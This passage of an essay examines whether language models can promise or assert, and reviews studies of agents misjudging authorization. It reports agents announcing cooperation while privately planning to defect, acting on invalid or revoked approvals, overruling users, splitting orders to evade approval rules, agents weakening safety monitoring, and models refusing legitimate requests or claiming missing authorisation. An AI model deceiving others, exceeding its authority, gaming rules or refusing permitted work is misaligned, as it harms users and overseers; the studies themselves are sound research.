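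It is doubtful that the model had promised anything. The researchers chose the announcements and told the model in the prompt that it had made one. They describe these announcements as costless and non-binding, but they didn't tell the model whether the announcements bind anyone. They did tell it to maximise its own payout. On Searle's account, the hearer must also want the promised act, but the other two fishers would much rather the model caught one fish than two.

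The 56.6% is also less striking next to a simple baseline. Three of the games offer two choices and three offer six. A model that ignored its own announcement would still match it by chance about half the time in the two-choice games and a sixth of the time in the six-choice games, so it would depart from its announcement in about 67% of scenarios on average. GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7%, so it may have given its announcements no weight. Most of the other models had rates below the baseline, and Qwen3-30B's was 29.4%.

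Shi and colleagues also had another model rate the reasoning behind 20,428 of these departures. In about half, the reasoning didn't mention the announcement. The ratings are imperfect evidence, since written reasoning can leave things out. In one of the paper's examples, the reasoning supports catching no fish, as announced, but the recorded catch is five.

In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught five fish after announcing that it would catch none, and justified this partly by saying that "there's no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules". The model may think that a promise binds only if someone will punish whoever breaks it, which would be a serious misunderstanding of promising. Or it may think that an announcement in this game doesn't count as a promise, which is a reasonable reading of the rules.

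### Breaking a promise and disagreeing about one

A model that clearly breaks a promise may still understand promising. A swindler who borrows money with no intention of repaying it understands what a promise to repay is, and relies on his victim understanding it too. A broken promise is evidence of a model's motives or its obedience to regulative rules, but it doesn't settle whether the model knows what made the promise binding.

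*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, comes closer to that question because its models chose their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. Each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted.

In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each does best by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order, but all five are better off if everyone orders the cheap one. In groups of only GPT-5.2 agents, the agents announced the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one 96.7% of the time, and in nearly all of these cases their private plans had already described doing so. This looks like ordinary insincerity, because such a plan only makes sense if the others might rely on the announcement.

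Groups of Llama-4-Maverick agents had a similar rate, 98.4%, but did the reverse. They announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which left everybody better off. Nobody at the table wanted them to order the expensive dish, so on Searle's account they hadn't promised to, and ordering the cheap one broke no promise. The rate is almost the same for both groups, so it can't be a measure of promise-breaking.

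The researchers then put different models in the same group. A single Llama agent that announced first among four Claude Opus 4.6 agents earned 0.02 points per round on average, while the Claude agents earned 2.62 each. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82 and they earned 2.37 each. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Shi and colleagues attribute them to how the models interpret announcements. Llama appears to treat other agents' announcements as commitments it can rely on, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk, the economists' term for statements that aren't binding and don't directly affect payoffs.

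If this explanation is right, the agents disagree about a constitutive question, whether saying "I'll order the cheap dish" *counts as* promising to order it, and not about whether people should keep their promises. Both sides could know that a promise creates a duty and still disagree about whether an announcement in this game is a promise.

Specialists also disagree about this. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) uses "promise theory", which defines a promise as a one-sided statement of intent that places no obligation on anyone. By that definition, every announcement in these games is a promise. Singh's structure, by contrast, requires a creditor, who is hard to identify when an agent has merely announced what it will eat.

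The evidence that the models really disagree is weaker than the payoffs suggest. When two Llama agents dined with three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 points more per round than the GPT agents, which is hard to explain if Llama is simply too trusting. In groups where one Llama agent announced first among four Claude agents, Llama's orders matched Claude's announcements 55% of the time, while Claude's orders matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time. If only Llama relied on what others announced, its rate should be the higher of the two.

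An agent can order the cheap dish because it trusts the others, because it wants the whole table to do well, or because it hasn't worked out that the expensive dish has a higher payoff. Its order alone doesn't show which reason it had. It would be more informative to ask the models whether an agent that has announced the cheap dish owes it to the others to order it, and whether one of them could release it from that obligation. Neither study included these questions.

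## Can a model take part in a practice, or only describe it?

If a model answered those questions well, it would show that it knew what a promise does. But its own announcement of a promise might still not be one, because knowing the rules of a practice doesn't make anyone a participant in it.

A foreigner may know a country's voting rules better than most of its citizens. She can explain who may vote, what spoils a ballot paper and how officials count the rest, but nothing she does with a ballot paper counts as voting. She lacks the standing to vote, and studying the rules won't give it to her. A citizen who has never understood how the count works still votes when he puts his ballot paper in the box.

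Philosophers who deny that language models perform speech acts don't always separate a model's knowledge from its standing to perform them. Some of their arguments, if sound, would show that a model doesn't understand what it is doing with words. Others would show only that nobody can hold it to account, which leaves open how well it grasps constitutive rules.

### No intentions, no promises

On Searle's account, an insincere promise is still a promise. A critic who denies that models can promise therefore has to argue that they have no intentions at all, not just that they are insincere.

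*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) cites the philosopher Reto Gubelmann, who argues that language models cannot speak, because speaking is a kind of action and action requires goals of one's own. In his view, even a single-celled organism strives to survive, whereas a watch or a language model has only the goals that people have given it. He tests this with a case in which ChatGPT gives someone hopeless advice about hunting deer. A human adviser might have blundered or been trying to protect the deer, but Gubelmann thinks it makes no sense to ask which of these ChatGPT did, because a model can only malfunction.

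Newer evidence makes this check less convincing. The GPT-5.2 agents that announced the cheap dish had usually written private plans to order the expensive one, which is different from naming the wrong dish by mistake. Gubelmann could reply that the goal of earning points came from the prompt, but his argument would then depend on where a model's goals come from, not on what it understands. According to Gvoždiak's *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025), Gubelmann argued in another 2024 paper that the norms of a language community leave traces in training text, and that models can in principle learn these norms. On his view, a model could know the norms of promising without ever promising anything, like the foreigner who knows the voting rules.

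Rosen and Dale (2024), in *LLMs Don't "Do Things with Words"*, mostly take it as a starting point that language models lack intentions. They argue that children learn to talk in order to get things, while a model learns to predict the next word, and that nothing in this training suggests it learns to use language intentionally. They therefore used GPT-3.5 as a speaker without intentions, to measure what intentions add to human conversation. They collected 179 comments from Reddit forums about *Star Wars*, *Star Trek* and dogs, along with 4,045 human replies, and had the model write 537 replies. The model's replies were significantly closer in meaning to the original comments than the human replies were.

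Rosen and Dale attribute the difference to human intention, but they assume that the model had none. People on Reddit joke and change the subject, while companies train chatbots to address what the user has written, so the model might have stayed on topic whether or not it had intentions. Rosen and Dale accept that the result provides very little information about language models themselves.

A more recent paper, *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), does make a claim about understanding. It argues that models can't learn causal relations and that reasoning about minds is causal reasoning, so models lack a theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, and therefore can't perform speech acts. If this were right, it would be a serious problem, because on Searle's account a person who promises wants the hearer to recognise what he intends.

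However, experiments can test what models are able to learn. In the skywalk case, most of the models predicted Robin's words from her mistaken belief, so they must have tracked that belief in some way. But Williams and Bayne, who reviewed earlier studies in 2024, considered this ability brittle at best.

Speech acts also differ in how much they require of a speaker. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that a chatbot can offer only a rote apology, because apologising properly takes an agent with certain capacities. A greeting doesn't require sincerity, so a model that feels nothing towards a user might still greet her. That depends partly on whether "hello" from a chatbot counts as courteous recognition, which a model can't settle by learning more about greetings.

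### Almost asserting

Williams and Bayne think chatbots come close to making assertions. Informing people is arguably part of a chatbot's purpose, and people keep using chatbots because they often do inform them. Chatbots also seem to perform different acts at different times, since users object when a chatbot invents a court case in a legal memo but not when it invents one for a detective story. A chatbot that has stated something can usually give reasons for it, defend it against a challenge or take it back, as people expect of someone who has made an assertion.

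The objections are that chatbots don't understand their words, have no beliefs or intentions, can't track what their audience thinks, and don't stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion. Williams and Bayne reply that chatbots may meet each requirement in part. For example, a blind person can partly grasp what "red" means from how people use the word, and perhaps a model can too. They also cite an experiment in which researchers found that patterns of activity inside two LLaMA models tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted this activity, the models treated false statements as true, so the patterns worked at least a little like beliefs.

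Williams and Bayne compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "Zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. She may have only a hazy idea of what a zoo is and little sense of what her listener already knows. They call her a "proto-asserter", somewhere between a child who can't assert anything and an adult who can. They think chatbots are also between the two, but don't claim that chatbots resemble toddlers in other ways.

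Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, whom they quote, object that nobody can perform a speech act to some degree. Searle's formula seems to support this, since an utterance either counts as a promise or doesn't. But the abilities behind a speech act can come in degrees even if the resulting status doesn't. A clever fifteen-year-old may understand an employment contract almost as well as a lawyer and still be unable to make one. The concept of proto-assertion describes a chatbot's abilities quite well, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot has committed itself to anything. If a chatbot proto-asserts that a shop is open and the user finds it shut, it is unclear whether she can hold the chatbot even partly responsible.

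### Keeping score

On the American philosopher Robert Brandom's account, to assert something is to undertake a commitment. The people in a conversation keep track of what each speaker is committed and entitled to, which he calls scorekeeping. If Ann says that the bridge is closed, her listeners treat her as committed to that claim and to what follows from it, such as that the bus can't cross. If somebody challenges her, she owes them a reason. She has these commitments regardless of what she was thinking when she spoke.

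If a commitment is a public status that other people assign, it seems a chatbot could have one once its users kept track of what it said. Users already do something similar when they point out that a chatbot has contradicted itself and ask it to explain.

Enzo Fenoglio of University College London uses Brandom's account to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) that people do all the scorekeeping. They decide whether a model's output is correct and answer for the consequences, and the output has no standing until somebody takes it up. To have commitments of its own, a speaker must belong to a practice in which participants assess one another. Fenoglio holds that a more capable model is no closer to belonging, because belonging is a position in the practice rather than an ability.

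One might object that models can keep score too, as the office assistants did with their ledgers. Fenoglio would probably answer that such a record only represents other people's commitments, since nobody is answerable to the assistant. But he leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system a position of the right kind. This concession is important because, if people confer the position, they may be able to confer it on things without human minds, as they already do when they let a company own property.

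Fenoglio also concludes that models don't understand, but this follows from his view that understanding *is* participation in shared practices. By that standard, the foreigner might seem not to understand elections. He could reply that she takes part in many other practices, in which people correct her and she corrects them. Even so, his argument can't show that a model would fail any of the six tests for grasping a constitutive rule, because he says that no evidence about behaviour could settle whether a model understands.

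Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set a more specific requirement. An asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and those it deals with must be able to sanction it. As Williams and Bayne explain, Butlin and Viebahn think that this kind of sanction has three conditions:

- Other people keep track of how credible the speaker is.
- The speaker is sensitive to this.
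- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

People can track a chatbot's reliability, and training on human feedback may make some models sensitive to it. Butlin and Viebahn argue that current chatbots fail only the last condition, because they have no interests that a loss of credibility could harm. They imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong readings, though nobody has punished it.

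This argument is about accountability, since a system could know everything about assertion and still have nothing to lose. But it is debatable whether an asserter needs something to lose. A dying man who no longer cares what anyone thinks of him can surely still say where he hid the money. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he remains the kind of being that others can harm, but then the requirement is about what kind of thing can speak, and hardly about credibility.

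If a model can't bear the commitments that its words seem to create, perhaps someone else can. In an example that Williams and Bayne retell, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but her father makes the request. Similarly, a chatbot might speak for the firm that runs it. Williams and Bayne object that an ordinary chat often has no clear candidate for the father's role, because nobody decided what the chatbot would say. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* likewise argues that treating chatbots as proxies can't fill the gap in responsibility. So either chatbots don't really speak, and people are mistaken about what they are reading, or people need a broader idea of responsibility. Who is legally bound by an agent's words is a separate question.

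Gvoždiak thinks that much of this debate applies theories designed for human speakers to something that works differently. He prefers to study the exchange between person and machine as a whole, including how people change their behaviour to make it work. Users often have to construct the context themselves, both for the model and to interpret its reply. In terms of Searle's formula "X counts as Y in context C", they have to supply C before anything the model writes can count as Y. This describes many chats well, but it leaves open whether the model could ever be a participant whose own words count.

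### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

Instead of joining a human practice alone, models might found one of their own, in which they would not need people to give them a place. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether groups of models can at least agree on a convention without anyone choosing it for them.

The experiment is a "naming game" played by 24 copies of the same model. At each step, the program picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of ten letters. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent sees a record of its last five games, including both players' letters and the points it won or lost. Nothing in the prompt indicates that the agent belongs to a larger group.

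Populations of all four models settled on a single letter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3 did so by about round 15, while the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these speeds are weak evidence of how quickly current models would agree.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory picked M 50.8% of the time. After two failed games, they favored M. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M went back to M 84.8% of the time. When the order was reversed, it went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Differences like this build up over many games until the whole group uses M.

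The researchers then tried to overturn an established convention by adding agents that always played the other letter. Theories of tipping points predict that a large enough committed minority will convert everyone else, and a similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%. Among the models, the threshold ranged from 2% in one case with Llama 3 to 67%, a majority, in one with Llama 2. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

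The researchers cast the model as an outside observer and ask it to predict what a player will do next. They then treat its prediction as that player's move, and call this "de-facto participation". In effect, they set up a counts-as rule under which describing a move counts as making it, and the model could play without knowing that this rule existed.

### When a shared habit is a norm

Anagnou and Salge propose three tests for whether a group of agents has a norm.

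- **Regularity:** does behaviour across the group become more uniform?
- **Social maintenance:** does the pattern disappear when the agents can no longer reward or punish one another?
- **Multiple equilibria:** do similar groups settle on different patterns?

Animals in a dry landscape may all drink at the same waterhole, but they would do so even if none of them cared what the others did, so this pattern fails the test of social maintenance. For a pattern to pass, agents must be able to affect one another's *stakes*, meaning anything they act as if they care about. A pattern also passes if the same community maintained it this way in the past and its members have since internalised it.

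Competition can produce a socially maintained pattern that isn't a norm. Trading firms race to react to prices faster than their rivals, and every such market pushes towards the fastest speed that technology allows. By contrast, a survey of more than 300 Indian villages found that nearly all landowners and labourers within a village divided the harvest on the same terms, while the terms differed even between villages with similar soil and rainfall. The environment didn't dictate the terms, so harvest sharing passes the test of multiple equilibria, which requires that more than one arrangement could be stable.

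Anagnou and Salge apply the tests to two experiments. In one, by Zhu and colleagues, a model reads several participants' wrong answers to a question and then gives its own. It often abandons an answer it got right when asked alone. The other experiment is the naming game. Anagnou and Salge also discuss a follow-up to it, in which Flint and colleagues found that larger groups have a stronger preference for one word. Above a certain size, every group that reaches agreement settles on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand simulated ones, depending on the model and the words.

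| Test | Agreeing with a majority | Naming game below the threshold | Naming game above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Social maintenance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Multiple equilibria | Not needed | Yes, but weakly | No |
| Is it a norm? | No | Yes | No |

The experiment on agreement fails because the other participants are only lines of text and can't react to what the model does. Anagnou and Salge call the model's conformity an "emulated regularity". People conform partly because others approve or disapprove, and their writing records the resulting pattern. A model trained on that writing reproduces the pattern in a setting where nobody has ever enforced it. The model may also have picked up something like the human motive. In a study they cite by Bito and colleagues, five of six models conformed more when acceptance seemed to matter, for example when ballots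 were named rather than secret.

A chatbot's "I promise" could be an emulated regularity too. The model would be reproducing words that bind people because others hold them to their promises, but nobody in the conversation can hold the model to its own. Anagnou and Salge warn that agents may apologise when sanctioned and then carry on as before, so they recommend measuring what agents do rather than what they say about it. An agent that apologised without changing its behaviour would closely fit the description of a rote apology.

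Even the naming game's pass is limited evidence about models, because the researchers supplied the points the agents were playing for. It shows that models can sustain a norm when someone gives them a stake in it, but not which norms they would form on their own. Fenoglio doesn't accept that the agents have a norm at all. He considers their convention a stable pattern that would become a norm only if people adopted it, for instance while overseeing the system. Anagnou and Salge disagree with him partly because they define a norm by how agents behave, whereas he defines it by the standing people give it.

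### What collective acceptance would add

Passing the three tests still wouldn't make a norm constitutive. Driving on the left could pass all of them and still be regulative.

The shared letter in the naming game looks like a coordinated habit and not yet a constitutive rule. The instructions, as Anagnou and Salge quote them, reward players for choosing the same "action" and give the letter nothing to name. An agent that plays Q after everyone else has settled on M makes a valid move and loses 50 points. The game does have constitutive rules, which determine what counts as a move or a match, but the researchers wrote those before the first round. The agents contributed a stable pattern like that of the speckled wood butterflies, which don't own property.

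The naming game lacks collective acceptance, a group's shared recognition that something has a certain status, as people recognise certain pieces of paper as money. The agents could hardly accept a letter on behalf of their group, since nobody has told them there is a group.

Acceptance would also show in how the agents judged one another. Suppose the group has settled on M as the name of some object, and two agents both call it Q. They match, so they gain 100 points each. If M is only a habit that helps agents match, they have made no mistake, but if the group accepts M as the object's name, both have still used the wrong name.

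Some human institutions probably arose without a plan, so it doesn't matter that the convention did too. A habit among models could become an institution if the models began to attach rights and duties to it.

Researchers could look for this by giving the agents something to share. For example, a group might have one printer, which jams and costs everyone points if two agents send it jobs at once. The agents have developed a habit of saying "M" before they print. Ida says "M" but then has to wait for a file, and Omar wants to use the idle printer. If "M" is only a signal that helps to avoid jams, Omar can go ahead, because there is no other job to collide with. If saying "M" counts as taking a turn, the turn is still Ida's, and Omar needs her permission even if he says "M" himself.

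The most informative answers would come from bystanders with no points at stake. If they objected when Omar took Ida's turn to print, but not when she gave it to him, they would be treating the turn as hers. They might still be reproducing what they had read about human queues. To test this, researchers could start a new group whose members can't object to or penalise one another. If those agents respected turns from the beginning, the practice would probably have come from their training rather than the group.

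## What happens when an agent misjudges what counts as what?

Unlike the agents at the printer, which could lose only points, an agent inside a company can spend real money because it has mistaken one thing for another.

### An approval that isn't one

For example, Pia asks her firm's purchasing agent to order two monitors for 600 euros. The agent's instructions include "Buy nothing without approval", so it posts the request in the team chat. Pia's colleague Marek replies "approved!" and the agent places the order. At this firm, only an entry that the budget holder, Lena, makes in the purchasing system counts as approval, so Marek broke no rule by encouraging the purchase, but he did not approve it either.

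The ban on buying without approval is regulative, and the rule about Lena's entry is constitutive. The agent waited for approval and could have explained the ban correctly. It was mistaken about what counts as approval, so repeating the ban more firmly would not help.

The firm could instead tell the agent to buy nothing until Lena has made an entry. That would prevent this mistake, but approval also determines which invoices the finance team pays and how much is left in the team's budget. As with ownership, an agent that understands approval as a status can apply a change, such as letting Lena's deputy approve orders, to all these rules at once.

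The opposite mistake is easier to miss. Lena makes the entry, but the agent refuses to order because the monitors look expensive. The firm loses no money and Pia may not complain, but the agent has misapplied the same constitutive rule.

### Whose word counts

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests for both mistakes with 135 pairs of office requests. The requests in each pair have the same wording and ask for the same action. Only one background fact differs, such as whether the system has verified a memo's author or whether the user's permissions cover a file. The model should act on one request and refuse the other, and it passes the pair only if it gets both right.

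Without any information about authors or permissions, ten models passed 5.8% of pairs. These passes can only be chance, since the two requests in each pair looked identical. Real agents often lack this information too. Siu and colleagues examined four related open-source systems that connect models to chats and tools, and none of them gives the model the sender's permissions. According to *multi user*, a documentation page for OpenClaw, one of these systems, anyone who can operate an agent can make it do anything it is able to do.

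When the researchers labelled each document with its author and listed the user's permissions, the models passed 49% of pairs. They refused 86% of unauthorised requests, up from 40%, but completed only about 63% of authorised ones, up from 61%. In an audit of 500 failures on authorised requests, 22% were refusals because the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, though a file's sensitivity doesn't settle whether this user may send it. In another 12%, the model claimed that some authorisation was missing when the system had not reported this.

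Few firms give their agents such a clear list. *DeputyBench* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) makes agents search business records for the deciding fact. In one example, an agent is asked to pay an invoice to a new recipient. In one version the firm has verified the recipient, and in the other verification has failed. The agent is not allowed to open the recipient's bank details until verification has succeeded. If verification has failed, an agent that opens every record at once and then refuses to pay has made the right decision about the payment, but it has already read bank details it was not allowed to open.

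The best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8% of 100 pairs. The researchers used trial runs to make these tasks harder, so the figure doesn't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary offices. In 78.3% of the violations in the unauthorised versions, the agent read too early. Only 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that had gathered enough evidence. Two configurations of Gemini 4 often read too early. Two of GPT-6.2 rarely did, but they refused between 31.8% and 45.2% of legitimate requests.

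In a separate experiment, Zhao and Lin told four models which checks to make, but not what the checks would show. On 12 tasks that restricted reading, the models' pass rates rose from between 30.6% and 86.1% of pairs to at least 97.2%. The models could apply the rule about what makes a payment authorised once it was pointed out, but had difficulty working out that such a rule applied. Pia's agent had the same difficulty, because it never checked what counts as approval at her firm. However, a model could follow such instructions with only regulative competence, as with the office policy on cancelling promises.

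In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models requests from several people at once, each with an authority level from 1 to 10. The higher-ranking person wins any conflict, such as when the chief executive wants to halt work on a new model and an engineer wants to continue. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 97.3 out of 100 for choosing which requests to accept. Carrying out the accepted requests was harder when people disagreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8%.

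These scores show that models can follow a ranking, but a higher rank does not by itself give someone standing, just as it does not entitle them to release someone from a promise. Yang and colleagues present the ranking as a feature of their test and recommend that real systems base authority on explicit rules about ownership, delegation and consent.

In another test, models guarded confidential records from users who sometimes made false claims of authority. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for protecting the records but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to see them. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, but its protection score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds of conversation. An agent that recognises a person's standing early in a conversation may therefore lose track of it later.

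Agents may also overrule the person whose decision it is. In *Worse Together* (2026), several users each had their own agent, and the agents shared either a group booking or a food order with a spending limit. In 65% to 77% of team episodes, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that contradicted another user's request, such as removing an item that user had asked for. Some of these changes may have happened because an agent acted before another agent's message reached it.

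### Approvals that run out

Even a valid approval covers only certain acts. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to anyone. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that in two cases its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that it had no satisfying explanation.

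Sometimes the software around the model makes the mistake. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products have since fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it. For example, a user approved a script, somebody rewrote it, and the product ran the new version under the old approval.

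*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this kind of lapse "authorization decay". An agent's access token, the digital key to a service, may still work after the agent has finished the task that justified it. The agent's permission to use the token is an institutional fact, separate from the software fact that the token works.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice when they lose their authority during a task. Five models updated records on working test services in 1,440 runs. The prompt allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions under which it was given still held. In some runs, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions after the agent had started. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, a factual notice, or a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often each model completed the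 task without valid authority when no software blocked it.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The totals for Claude Fable 5 are smaller because Anthropic's safety filter refused some of its runs.

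The first column is weak evidence about the models, because in 22 of the 36 runs nothing the agent could read would have revealed the change. The runs with notices are more informative, because the notices stated what had happened without telling the agent what to do. The three strongest models almost always held back in these runs, so they evidently understood that a withdrawn approval no longer authorises anything. Most of Qwen's failures with notices happened because it submitted its change before a notice could arrive.

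With the status tool, the agent had to decide for itself to check the status. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 12. Sonnet's results with notices show that it knew what a withdrawal does, so its main problem was not checking whether one had happened.

Ordinary tests of agents can miss this failure. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark and withdrew the agent's authority just before its first change. Four of the five models still made the change in every run, and the benchmark's scorer gave them full marks. The scorer compares only the final contents of the database, where a customer's new address looks the same whether or not anyone had authorised the agent to enter it.

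### What the agent's notes leave out

Agents that work for weeks rely on stored notes, and a note can make an action appear authorized when nobody authorized it. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tested this with pairs of models. The first model turned a history of permissions, restrictions and revocations into a stored record. The second received that record and a request, but not the history.

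The tests covered purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. When the first model updated its record step by step, the record wrongly showed permission for up to 50.2% of unauthorised requests. The second model acted on such a false permission in 98.6% of trials. The misjudgement was the first model's, since the second made no mistake about what permission is and had no reason to doubt the record. Requiring each stored permission to point to a valid event in the history reduced the problem considerably but also led to more refusals of legitimate requests.

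An agent's note can be accurate but omit information the agent will need later. Suppose the agent records that Pia may order monitors, but not that her permission came from Lena's deputy. If Lena later withdraws the deputy's authority, Pia's permission may end too, unless she also has permission from somebody else. The agent can't work this out from its note. *ResidualAuth* (2026) checks for such gaps by applying further revocations to models' saved memories.

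The rule about what counts as approval can also change. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) loaded five commercial and open-source memory systems with an old policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy let a company release software after one reviewer approved it, which is in effect a rule that one review counts as approval.

In the main test, two of the five systems returned both policies, one of them only because its usual filter was switched off. Both systems ranked the revoked policy first, and agents acted on it in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. The agents saw only the text of the policies, without dates or any mark of revocation, so a careful person could have made the same mistake. Asking the models to disregard outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%. Removing revoked policies before the agent saw them lowered it to zero.

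### Whom an agent's words bind

Suppose the supplier ships Pia's monitors, though nobody at her firm approved the purchase. The supplier received an order from the firm's account and can't see the firm's internal rules. The agent's act may therefore count as the firm's order in contract law without counting as an approved purchase inside the firm.

Existing law mostly treats software as a tool of whoever uses it. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs did or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly protects a contract that a program makes, if the law attributes the program's action to the person the contract would bind. Under these rules, Pia's firm has probably bought the monitors.

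The answer could be different if the supplier had reason to know that something was wrong. In 2024 the United Nations' trade law commission adopted a model law on automated contracting, which countries can enact. It includes an optional rule for cases where a system does something its user could not reasonably have expected. The other party can't rely on that action if they knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

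Courts have also had to decide whose knowledge matters. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The platform reversed the trades, arguing that they rested on a mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled against the platform after considering what the programmer had known and believed when writing the program. This approach suits a program that always responds to the same input in the same way. Nobody at Pia's firm chose how the agent would respond to Marek, so it is less clear whose knowledge a court should examine.

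An agent can also cost its firm money without making a contract. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. The airline's policy, posted on another page of its website, did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning carelessly giving false information that somebody reasonably relies on. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a court can hold a firm responsible for a chatbot's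 words without deciding whether the chatbot made a promise or an assertion of its own.

Whether an agent's act counts as its user's act can also depend on the other party's terms. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask whether people must use their online accounts themselves or may let an automated proxy do so. If the supplier accepts only orders that a person places, the agent's click might not count as an order from Pia.

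Firms will also want to know why an agent did something. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) discusses what a software agent would need in order to explain itself to others and demand explanations from them. It adopts a three-phase account of accountability, in which one party gives information and the other questions it and then reaches a judgment. A list of purchases would show only that Pia's agent had made an unauthorised order. A useful explanation would include the fact that the agent took Marek's message as approval, which would show that the mistake was about his standing.

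### Writing the counts-as rules down

One remedy is to keep the counts-as rules outside the model, where people can read and correct them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis by Benoît Alcaraz at the University of Luxembourg, proposes such a system. Its agents learn by trial and error, and separate advisers supervise them, as Jiminy Cricket advises Pinocchio.

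In one of the designs that Alcaraz builds on, the environment labels each situation the agent reaches. Constitutive norms then determine from these labels whether the agent has committed a violation, and the agent adjusts its behaviour accordingly. In Alcaraz's version, a reasoning program also weighs arguments from several interested parties about whether a norm applies in that situation. He tested the system in simple simulations, including one with a taxi. The agents were not language models, so the results don't show how well the method would work for an office assistant.

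At Pia's firm, the separate layer would contain the rule that the budget holder's entry counts as approval. The model would only have to report who made which entry. When Lena went on leave, an administrator could add her deputy without retraining the model. Somebody would still have to check the rules, since a model that helps write them may confuse a status with a duty, as GPT-4 did. Alcaraz acknowledges that people often have to write such norms by hand, and he offers an algorithm that extracts some of the underlying arguments from data.

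He also studies "norm avoidance", in which an agent games the norms. Suppose Pia's firm relaxes its ban so that only orders above 500 euros need approval. An agent could then avoid approval by buying the two monitors in separate orders of 300 euros each. The firm would need another counts-as rule, under which related purchases count as one order. Once somebody notices this gap, an explicit layer makes it easy to repair.

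### Asking for a ruling

Rules written in advance won't cover every case. Suppose Lena is on holiday and emails "fine by me" about the monitors. Her firm may never have considered whether an email from the budget holder can replace an entry in the purchasing system.

Gillian Hadfield, who worked on both studies of silly norms, argues with colleagues that AI agents will need institutions to settle such questions. Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast had earlier developed a theory of how groups maintain order without a central enforcer, in which an institution classifies behaviour as wrongful or acceptable and ordinary members of the group punish wrongdoers. This works only if everybody relies on the same classification, so the institution has to be clear, stable and impartial. Courts provide such rulings for people, but Hadfield and her colleagues want institutions that AI systems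 can understand and that work at the speed of AI.

Pia's firm could set up a service that rules on whether Lena's email counts as approval. If the firm gave this service the final word, a ruling that the email counts would make it count, much as a judge's order stands until a higher court overturns it, even if the judge had no power to make it.

Hadfield and Weingast's theory would need some extension to cover such cases. It explains how a group comes to punish the same behaviour, but nobody wants to punish Lena for sending an email, and the firm only needs to know whether the email had any effect.

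The agent would also have to realise that there was something to ask. Pia's agent took Marek's "approved!" at face value, so it would have had no question for the service. Similarly, in two thirds of the failures on authorised requests in Zhao and Lin's tests, the agent never reached the record that would have settled the matter. There don't seem to be any published tests of whether language models would consult such an institution when they should.

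### Blocking invalid acts

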